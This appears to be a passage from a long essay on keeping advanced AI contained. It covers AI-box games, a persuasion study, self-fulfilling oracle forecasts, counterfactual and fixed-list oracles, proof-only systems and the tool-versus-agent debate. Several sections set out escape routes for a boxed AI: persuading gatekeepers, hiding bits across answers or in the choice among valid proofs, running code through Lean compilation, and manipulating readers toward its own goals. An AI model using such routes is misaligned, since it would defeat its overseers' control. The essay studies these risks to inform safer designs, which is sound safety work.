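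Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. He attributed his win as the AI to a prepared script and emotional trickery. He refused to release the logs, but someone who had read them confirmed that the players had followed the rules. He also wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that AI victories were the exception. In a later round, he lost both games. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer describes releasing a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake.

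Readers of that account objected that gatekeepers who win easily may not bother to report it, so the published games probably overstate how often the AI gets out. They also said that a gatekeeper might give in to publicise the dangers of AI, or take a secret bribe, and that everyone knows typing the losing phrase will not release a real superintelligence. One reader offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could persuade him, and predicted that nobody would accept. The engineer replied that the game is much harder for the AI player than the real situation would be, because the player is only human, has a few hours and needs the gatekeeper's consent.

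The rules also prevent two obvious precautions, taking time to think and consulting real colleagues. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game the AI player lost, said that with a real AI he would sleep on any plausible argument and ask other smart people about it. Delay might have helped the gatekeeper whom Tuxedage defeated, who decided on reflection that releasing the AI had been a mistake.

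If the players reported them honestly, the role-plays refute the claim that no sensible person could give in. But they are too few and too selective to show how often a gatekeeper would fail, and they did not test the safeguards that a serious laboratory would probably use.

### Measuring persuasion

Evidence about persuasion itself is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a human or an AI without telling them which. They compared the persuaders' effects with those of an AI that chatted about something non-political.

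The human persuaders came from three groups, and the best performers in each could win up to £1,000. The tournament players were the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed to change strangers' minds. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and each had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

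| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament players | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour training sessions. They could practise against the AI, reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. They still finished 4.1 points behind it. Their improvement over their earlier results was too small to distinguish from chance.

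Slowing the AI down worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

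In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control chat, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

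Unlike gatekeepers, the participants had no duty to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds, and shifting an opinion about policy is much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule. But the AIs were ordinary models from 2025 and 2026, far short of superintelligence, and they already did better than experts. The fading effect is reassuring about slow changes in opinion but not about escape, because a single mistake by a gatekeeper could let the AI out. The most useful finding for an oracle's keepers is that short, slow answers are less persuasive. Restricting an AI to such answers does not make it harmless, though, since this only reduced its persuasiveness to that of coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points.

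### Forecasts that cause what they predict

An oracle can also affect the world through an ordinary forecast, without persuading anyone to release it or giving anyone a procedure to follow. Suppose people ask for the probability that a bank will fail. The risk is 0.05 if the oracle announces nothing, but depositors who read an alarming forecast will withdraw their money. If the oracle announces a probability *q*, the true probability becomes

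*p* = 0.05 + 0.9*q*

Announcing a 0.05 risk of failure raises the risk to 0.095, so the forecast is too low once people read it. Correcting it to 0.095 raises the risk again, to 0.1355. A forecast *q* stays accurate after it is announced only if *q* = 0.05 + 0.9*q*, which gives *q* = 0.5. An oracle that had to publish an accurate number would therefore make the bank ten times as likely to fail.

An oracle that maximised its score could do even worse. A common scoring method penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The average penalty is

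*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Announcing 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25, because the outcome is then as unpredictable as a coin toss. Announcing 1 makes the true probability 0.95 and gives a penalty of only 0.05. Announcing 0 also gives 0.05, so reassuring everyone and starting a panic would score equally well. If depositors were slightly more nervous and the 0.9 in the formula were 0.92, announcing certain failure would give the best score, with a penalty of 0.03. The oracle would then ruin the bank because failure would be easier to predict than survival, even if it had no goal of harming anyone.

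Giving the oracle more freedom in its wording makes the problem worse, because it can search for the phrasing most likely to make its answer come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want a prediction that helps keep itself from coming true. A good warning about an epidemic leads people to stop the epidemic. Scoring the oracle on what happens after they read the warning would penalise it for being useful.

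### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a solution called the counterfactual oracle. The oracle writes an answer, and there is a small chance, say 1 in 100, that the system erases it before anyone reads it. If this happens, an automatic process waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is therefore

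reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if it does not, *F* is the quantity that people asked about, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score for reporting the true expected value. The squared penalty is such a rule as long as the forecast can't influence the outcome.

In the bank example, the oracle is scored only when nobody sees its forecast. An unseen forecast can't start a panic, so the risk in those cases is 0.05 whatever the oracle writes. A forecast of 0.05 gives the lowest average penalty, 0.0475. The oracle has no advance information about whether the system will erase its answer, so it writes 0.05 every time. When people read the forecast, the true risk rises to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. The published forecast is too low by almost half, but the bank is far safer than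 after an accurate forecast of 0.5.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read its predictions, so its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. This confirms that the scoring works as intended, but the network was too simple to try to manipulate anyone, so the test provides no evidence about how a capable AI would behave.

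A counterfactual oracle suits warnings, because it predicts what will happen if nobody hears the warning. It can answer at any length, and people can ask many questions at once. But an automatic process must be able to score each answer without anyone reading it. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must be prepared to run the trial even when the system has erased the oracle's answer. The oracle is poorly suited to inventions, since nobody can build and test a machine from unseen plans.

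The system will also sometimes erase an answer that people badly need, and they must not ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle could expect them to read the second one's answer, and the first oracle's forecast would no longer describe a world without forecasts. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if it needed 500 of them to learn a task and the system erased 1 in 100, it would have to answer about 50,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so users lose no real answers.

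### Choosing from a fixed list

The low-bandwidth oracle limits what the AI can write. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had already suggested allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that any attempt at persuasion would take much longer. Armstrong and O'Rourke generalise this to a list of permitted answers that people have judged safe in advance. Choosing one of 1,000 options conveys about 10 bits, while a page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, can hold 24,000 bits.

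The number of bits in an answer is only a rough measure of its danger. A "yes" could start a war if a government had asked whether to attack, and an oracle limited to one word could still steer events over many questions. The protection comes mainly from the list. If people have checked all 1,000 options, a hostile oracle can do no worse with one question than choose the worst option they were prepared to accept. A short list makes this checking possible, since nobody could check everything an unrestricted oracle might write.

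People read this oracle's answers before it receives a score, so it can still make its own predictions come true. Asking it which of 1,000 banks will fail next would be a mistake, because naming almost any bank could start a run on that bank. A question is suitable if announcing the answer does not change which answer is best. The question of which of 1,000 chemical compounds binds most strongly to a given protein meets this condition, because the oracle's answer does not affect the chemistry.

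The list can also handle questions with no obvious correct answer. Suppose people want to know which of many research projects to fund. If they fund only the oracle's choice, they can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its own choice turns out. The method is flexible because the judges can decide what counts as better without writing down their criteria. But it requires funding a second project each time, and it rewards the oracle for choosing work that impresses the judges.

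Splitting a long answer into short ones can defeat the limit. Suppose people believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe but want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't score the first half until they have the second, the two oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that optimized for its total reward over many questions could also spread a dangerous message across its answers, and 100 answers of 10 bits each could hold about 125 characters of text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to score each answer and end the episode before asking the next question.

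### What the two designs assume about motives

Armstrong and O'Rourke are deliberately pessimistic about the oracle's abilities, assuming that it may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of the answers it could write would eventually lead to its release. They are much more optimistic about its goals, modeling it as an agent that pursues only the reward for the current episode. Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption about BoMAI's goals.

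The counterfactual oracle design works only if reward is the oracle's only goal. If the system erases 1 answer in 100, people read the other 99, and nothing limits what those answers contain. An oracle that wanted more computing power for its own sake, for example, would give up some reward to influence its readers. Even if reward were its only goal, the oracle would have to be unable to tamper with the automatic scoring or the choice of which answers to erase. Scoring can shape what an AI learns, but it doesn't guarantee that the score will be the AI's only goal. The design therefore can't replace alignment, because someone must first produce an AI with a suitably narrow goal, perhaps by training a predictor that has no preferences about outcomes.

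The safety of the low-bandwidth oracle depends less on its motives. In Carlsmith's terms, the counterfactual design is meant to reduce *W*, the value of a successful takeover to the AI, while the list reduces *p*, its chance of success. An oracle with its own long-term plan still gets only 10 bits per question and can choose only from options that people have already checked. But it might accept a low score for years and use its choices to gradually push events in a direction it prefers.

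People could use both methods at once. The oracle could report the bank's risk as one of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so its answer would convey fewer than 7 bits, and the system could score only the forecasts it erases. An oracle that optimized only for its score would then report 5%, and one with other goals could only choose a misleading percentage, which could still start a run on the bank.

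## A system that outputs only machine-checked proofs

The fixed list of answers protects an oracle's users because people can check every option in advance, but it limits the oracle to short answers. A mathematical proof can be much longer and still be checked, because a simple program can verify it line by line, regardless of who wrote it or why. An AI that could output only machine-checked proofs could not convince anyone of a false theorem, even if it were brilliant and hostile.

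### An AI that has never heard of people

Byrnes's "mathematician AGI" outputs only machine-checked proofs, and its training data is curated to include only mathematics. As he warned, it might still work out from its own construction that somebody built it.

The AI could also learn about its makers from the training material. Mathematicians name theorems after one another, and even a library without names shows which questions somebody thought worth answering. If the AI keeps receiving new problems, it has another reason to suspect that someone is sending them. Its designers would also struggle to confirm that it was still ignorant, because it might hide what it had worked out. Other forms of data curation would withhold less. A 2024 forum post listed under *AI Boxing (Containment)* argues for training leading AIs only on Sumerian texts, which mention people but not computers.

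Byrnes also objects that such an AI would be a toy and would not stop rival groups, and this objection holds with or without leaks. Leaks matter only if safety depends on the AI's ignorance. Proof checking does not depend on it, because the checker's result for a given proof is the same however much the AI knows about people. The filter can therefore work without the data curation.

### How a checker works

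Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers, *a* and *b*, is even. A number is even if it is twice a whole number, so the proof starts with *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k*, where *j* and *k* are whole numbers. It then rewrites *a* + *b* as 2(*j* + *k*) and gives *j* + *k* as the whole number that the definition requires. The checker confirms that each step follows from a fixed set of rules and that the last line matches the statement. If the proof gave *j* + *k* + 1 instead, the checker would reject it, because twice that number is 2 more than *a* + *b*. Checking the proof takes no insight, and a formal proof of a famous conjecture has many more steps of the same kind.

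A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks each proof. The software that finds the proof can be enormous, faulty or malicious, but its proof still has to pass the kernel. Users have to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it and the statement they asked the AI to prove, but they don't have to trust the AI.

The checks have to rule out some simple tricks. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author skip a step. An author can also add axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof, and one contradictory axiom is enough to prove anything. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) therefore count a translation into Lean as successful only if it compiles with no "sorry" and no extra axioms.

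### Letting only the checker read the output

The idea of letting only a proof checker see a boxed AI's output goes back to at least about 2011, when a participant in the online discussion *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* proposed building an AI that takes statements in a simple formal notation and returns proofs in an equally simple one. Its keepers would use it to prove that the code of another AI, the one they wanted to run, was correct. The participant thought that writing a provably correct checker would be challenging but doable.

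The proposal was a reply to someone who had pointed out that nobody had ever proved the correctness of software nearly as complex as an AI would be, and that a proof might not cover every case people care about. A boxed prover could help with the labour of proving, but not with the missing cases. The plan depends on people already knowing which properties would make an AI do what they want, and writing those properties down would be a large part of solving alignment.

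The checker is still a very strict filter. If the keepers see only its verdict and then delete the proof, they receive one bit per statement. The AI can refuse to prove a true theorem, but it can't get a sound checker to accept a false statement. If the keepers read the proof, the AI can send them much more information, because most theorems have many valid proofs and it can choose among them. A proof with 800 places where either of two steps would work could hide 800 bits, or about 100 characters of text. AI proofs can be long enough to offer many such choices. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page AI proof, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

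Deleting the proof matters little when people have written a program themselves and only want to know whether it is correct, but mathematicians would lose a great deal, because the argument is often more valuable to them than knowing whether the theorem is true.

A hostile AI could also attack the proof checker. Lean source files can contain programs that run during compilation, so a careless keeper would be running the AI's code outside the box. It would be safer to extract the bare proof on an isolated machine and pass it to a separate, very small checker. One participant in the 2011 discussion mentioned HOL Zero, a checker whose developers kept it small so that people could verify it more easily. They paid $100 to anyone who found a flaw that let a false theorem through, though a superintelligence would have a stronger incentive to look for one.

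### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker can't tell whether a statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write software for a pump that delivers a painkiller, and to prove that

dose(*t*) ≤ 5 for every minute *t*

where the dose is in milligrams. The hospital wants the pump never to give a dangerous amount, and 5 milligrams is a safe dose. The AI returns a program that sets dose(*t*) = 5 for every *t*. The proof is trivial, since 5 ≤ 5, and the checker correctly accepts it. The pump then delivers 300 milligrams in an hour, and the patient dies.

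The hospital could add a rule that the total over any 60 consecutive minutes must not exceed 20 milligrams. That would exclude the lethal program, but a pump that delivers nothing would satisfy both rules, and so would one that delivers the whole hour's allowance in the first four minutes. A human programmer would probably have asked what the hospital wanted. A hostile AI could search all the programs that meet the written rules and pick the most harmful one.

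Mathematicians have the same problem on a smaller scale. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers are never negative, so a formula that looks right can mean something its author did not intend. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's library of problems stated in Lean, relies on careful human review to catch faulty statements. Its maintainers also plan to use AlphaProof, an AI that finds proofs, to help catch them. If it finds a two-line proof of a famous unsolved problem, the formal statement is probably wrong.

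A formal proof is also little evidence that an informal explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the proof, and a user might easily have concluded that the original argument was sound.

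Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper together with a Lean version. One estimate in the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two different proofs. But anyone who learns the argument from the paper is reading text that Lean did not check. A boxed AI that could output such text alongside its proofs would have an unchecked way to communicate with people.

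Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the halting-problem argument against boxes, this rules out a method that always works, but people can still check a particular translation. A short statement about whole numbers is easy to compare with its formal version, and the comparison gets harder as statements get longer and vaguer.

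### The test in 2026

Events in 2026 make it easier to judge whether a system that outputs only proofs would be useful. In August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, with Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) reported that the code contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

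About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the results without formal proofs might be faulty. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Proof checkers catch this kind of mistake, which a tired reader can miss. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

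Outside experts have since commented on parts of the collection, but they are far from checking all of it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the majority that have no Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him.

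If OpenAI had released only what Lean could check, readers would have received fewer than half of the main results. They could have relied on those theorems without trusting the model or refereeing its arguments, as long as someone had confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended results. Such checking may be getting faster. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours finding its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, formalising and verifying it.

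The theorems may also be useful outside mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that such advances could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, and lists results in coding theory and lattice cryptography from another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. In late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The Hindustan Times notes that the hypothesis has implications for fields from computational biology to database management. If these results hold up, "toy" is too dismissive a word, although nobody has yet used them to develop a medicine or build a machine.

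Useful theorems can also be dangerous. Several encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers rely on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. A correct proof that those problems are easy, with a practical method for solving them, could expose large amounts of encrypted data. Checking a proof establishes that the theorem is true, but people still have to decide whether the proof is safe to publish.

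The October release is evidence that checkable output is useful, but it does not support data curation. OpenAI did not confine the model to formal proofs or keep information about people out of its training data. The papers cite human mathematicians, and ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports a dispute over how much the results depend on their work. Nobody knows whether an AI trained on mathematics alone could have done as well.

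### What people can state formally

Software is probably the most valuable product that people can already specify in this way. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000. Proofs of this kind are rare partly because they are so much longer than the programs they cover. Another reason, according to participants in the 2011 discussion, is that requirements keep changing and each change calls for new theorems. An AI that wrote proofs cheaply would reduce both obstacles.

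Verified software partly answers Byrnes's objection about rival groups, because it could close many of the holes that any rogue AI might use to break into computers, whoever released it. Verified software could also strengthen sandboxes. It would not stop an AI from tricking an employee into handing over a password, and a proof about software normally assumes that the hardware works as described.

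In engineering, a proof can establish that a bridge will carry a given load if steel and wind behave according to certain equations, but only measurement can show whether they do. Medicine is much harder because nobody has a set of equations from which to prove that a new drug will cure a patient without harming her. In policy and strategy, people don't even agree on what to ask for. One participant in the 2011 discussion imagined the ancient Romans writing a complete list of things an AI must never do. They would not have thought of radiation that causes cancer, and they would not have forbidden slavery, because they kept slaves.

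Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" hope to extend this boundary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a system with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The model can include probabilities, so the guarantee might be that the chance of a given harm stays below a stated limit. Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs apply to the model rather than to the physical world, and that for many of the threats people fear most, nobody is close to having an adequate model.

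The proofs of 2026 strengthen the optimists' case on one point, since finding a proof now looks much less like the bottleneck. They don't resolve Dickson's objection, because a verifier only checks a proof against a given model and specification. An untrusted AI could help write both, but people would have to judge that work without a checker. They could probably do this well for a sorting program, but with a plan to cure a disease or govern a country, they would again depend on the AI having good motives.

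## Tool AI, and why tools became agents

A tool AI works out which actions would achieve a goal and shows them to a person, who decides what to do. It could help with medicine, strategy and other matters where a proof checker is no use because nobody knows how to state the problem formally. Its supporters hope that people could trust its advice because it would have no motives.

Holden Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known case for this design in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The institute wanted a theory for building "Friendly" AI, meaning an agent whose goals fit what humans want. Karnofsky thought it had neglected a safer option.

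### A planner that stops before acting

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. A user who dislikes a route can ignore it or change the settings. The program isn't designed to maximise anything through the user's choice, so nothing in its design would lead it to deceive the user.

Karnofsky compared two programs that both start by calculating the action *A* that would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool shows the user *A*, its probable effects, and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instruction to act. He believed this was possible with nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

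He distinguished tool AI from boxed oracles. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents that people hoped to control by force or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would have no wish to escape or deceive. If it needed more data, it would report this and explain why instead of collecting the data itself. If people wanted it to improve itself, they could stop the process after a set number of rounds and still have a tool.

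The main attraction of tool AI was that people could experiment with it. Karnofsky imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument from the institute that its AI was friendly. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute then switched on an all-powerful agent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. With a tool, people could read a plan, find the fault and adjust the program before anything happened. He said tools were dangerous too, but much less so.

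### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky accepted that such a system might turn out to be the best option, but he denied that it was an obvious option or that it would make the institute's work unnecessary.

He argued that a tool and an agent would be far more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. Both need a model of the world, a way to identify the user within that model, and a way to find good plans among far too many to check. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much finding good plans involves. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. People did this by studying the structure of the problem and writing new software, so to outdo them, an AI would have to do original research and write its own programs.

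Searching over plans is not most of agency, and the reply does not claim that it is. A route planner, for example, searches but is not an agent. But search comes closer to agency in a system that does research. Such a system must choose which experiment to run next and which program to write, based on the results it expects. Removing the final instruction to act still leaves a system that acts constantly within its own computer.

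A 2014 forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another, simpler way for a tool to become an agent. Suppose a hospital asks a tool AI for the best plan to shorten its waiting lists using the resources it has. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at scheduling than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge of the schedule. If the hospital takes this advice, the AI becomes an agent without having deceived anyone.

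### The trouble with explaining a plan

Yudkowsky's second argument is that users may be unable to check a tool's result from the summary that Karnofsky described. The true explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. They could make the protein and test it, but they could not test a plan for a war or an economy that way before carrying it out.

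The programmers might therefore require plans that people can understand. The program then needs a rule for choosing its explanation, and Yudkowsky considered several. Suppose a sick man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. If the rule rewards explanations that leave him with accurate beliefs, the program might tell him that he will certainly die soon. If he kills himself in response, the prediction comes true and he is rid of the disease without paying for treatment. If the rule rewards good outcomes, the program may tell him something false that leads him to do the right thing. If it rewards his happiness, the program may talk him into taking drugs.

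Every plan has countless effects, so even an honest summary of one has to leave some out. A program can't pick out the effects worth mentioning unless it knows what people care about. Yudkowsky illustrated this with two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection.

Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more precise proposal. He supposed that somebody had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. A fixed procedure would do the printing and answering, so nothing in the program would choose words for their influence on the reader. People would adjust the program until its policies looked safe and then carry them out by other means.

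This proposal avoids the case of the sick man if the fixed procedure exists. Yudkowsky doubted that it could exist for AIXI, which predicts what it will observe by combining an enormous number of programs. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no human has thought of, so there is nothing readable to print. AIXI's goals also concern only its own observations, and nobody knew how to make it aim at anything in the outside world. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, but its makers gave it a display that people understand. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is trivial compared with a human brain. The program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting Netflix users' film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways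 of finding out.

Yudkowsky's third argument follows from the other two. "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is an English sentence that somebody has to turn into a program. Karnofsky's sketch didn't specify how the AI would understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans or explain them. Building a non-agentic AI was therefore an unsolved technical problem that called for much the same specialists as building a Friendly agent.

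### Which replies still hold

Language models have weakened the third argument. They learned from huge amounts of text to interpret requests and explain plans in ordinary language, without anyone first writing down a theory of what users want. A current model asked about the burning house would probably mention the music collection. Two of Yudkowsky's four missing parts now exist in usable form.

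The second argument has held up better. A fluent explanation need not describe the calculation that produced the answer, and networks with billions of parameters are much harder to understand than the Netflix program. Companies also train their models on people's ratings of the answers, which favours wording that pleases the reader. This is a mild version of the rule that rewards the user's happiness. Current models still lack Karnofsky's fixed and neutral printing procedure, though Scientist AI, a proposed predictor trained without goals, is intended to have something close to it.

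Yudkowsky was also right that programmers would want to build software that acts without asking a person, since asking is often too slow or costly. Karnofsky had called tools the normal form of software. Yudkowsky answered that people notice the programs that interact with them and forget the ones that act on their own, such as those that adjust a car's fuel mixture or place trades within microseconds.

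### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky (2016) withdrew much of his argument in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*. Few AI experts had endorsed the institute's worries, and he had assumed that the others had good reasons not to. He had thought the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate. After getting to know people in the field, he concluded that most of them had never looked into the matter. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he saw no AI researcher respond with anything like his distinction.

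His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives technical reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer. In 2012 he had known both were possible but thought them unlikely.

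He concluded that the approach was more likely to prove infeasible than he had thought, but not that tools would be as dangerous as agents or that they had no potential. Researchers' silence is weak evidence on whether tools are safer, since by his own account few of them had considered it. The technical reasons are stronger, and they concern what is easy to build.

### Why agents might win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern gave two reasons to expect agents to displace tools even if everyone agreed that tools were safer.

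People pay for results, and advice is only a step towards them. A driver, for example, would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the process down, and the owner loses more by keeping that person involved as the AI improves. Suppose a decision takes 10 minutes, 9 for the AI's analysis and 1 for a manager's approval. Removing the manager saves only a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the analysis takes 5.4 seconds but the approval still takes 60, so removing the manager makes the whole process about 12 times faster.

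The person using a tool AI may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", each team combines humans and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because a human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Gwern grants that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but expects the pressure for it never to go away.

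Second, an agent should be better at thinking, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system must locate a boundary between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, and each example shows only whether one point is above or below the boundary. If the points are chosen at random, the system needs roughly 1,000 examples. If it can choose each point, it can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time and finish after 10 examples, since 2^10 = 1,024. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows the same advantage on a larger scale. Training it to predict human moves brought it to professional level, and playing against itself made it superhuman.

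Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate. This is right about the best possible agent, given enough data to learn when not to act. It doesn't show how large the advantage is, or that any particular training method will achieve it. The essay also counts as "actions" many things that have little to do with danger, such as a network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely, which a network can make without having any preference about what happens in the world. So there is much broader evidence that internal choices improve performance than that a system must pursue goals outside its computer.

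Some people also dispute the economic case for agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that many narrow services would outcompete general agents. Others expect agents to be useful but think most of the intelligence will come from large models trained to predict a fixed body of text, because that is the most efficient way to turn computing power into knowledge.

### From predicting text to doing the work

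The evidence since then has been more mixed than either side expected. In the late 2010s, AlphaGo and its successors made it seem that advanced AI would consist of agents. But the most general systems of the early 2020s were text predictors. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, only continued the text it was given. At that point, Karnofsky's original view that advanced AI would be a tool looked more accurate than his retraction.

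Much human writing describes people pursuing goals, so a language model that predicts it well can also produce the next step of a plan. If a program runs the model's suggestions on a computer and returns the results as new text, the model becomes part of an agent. Within weeks of GPT-3's release, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Gwern had thought the danger of planners inside a tool was mostly theoretical, but he changed his mind when he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents.

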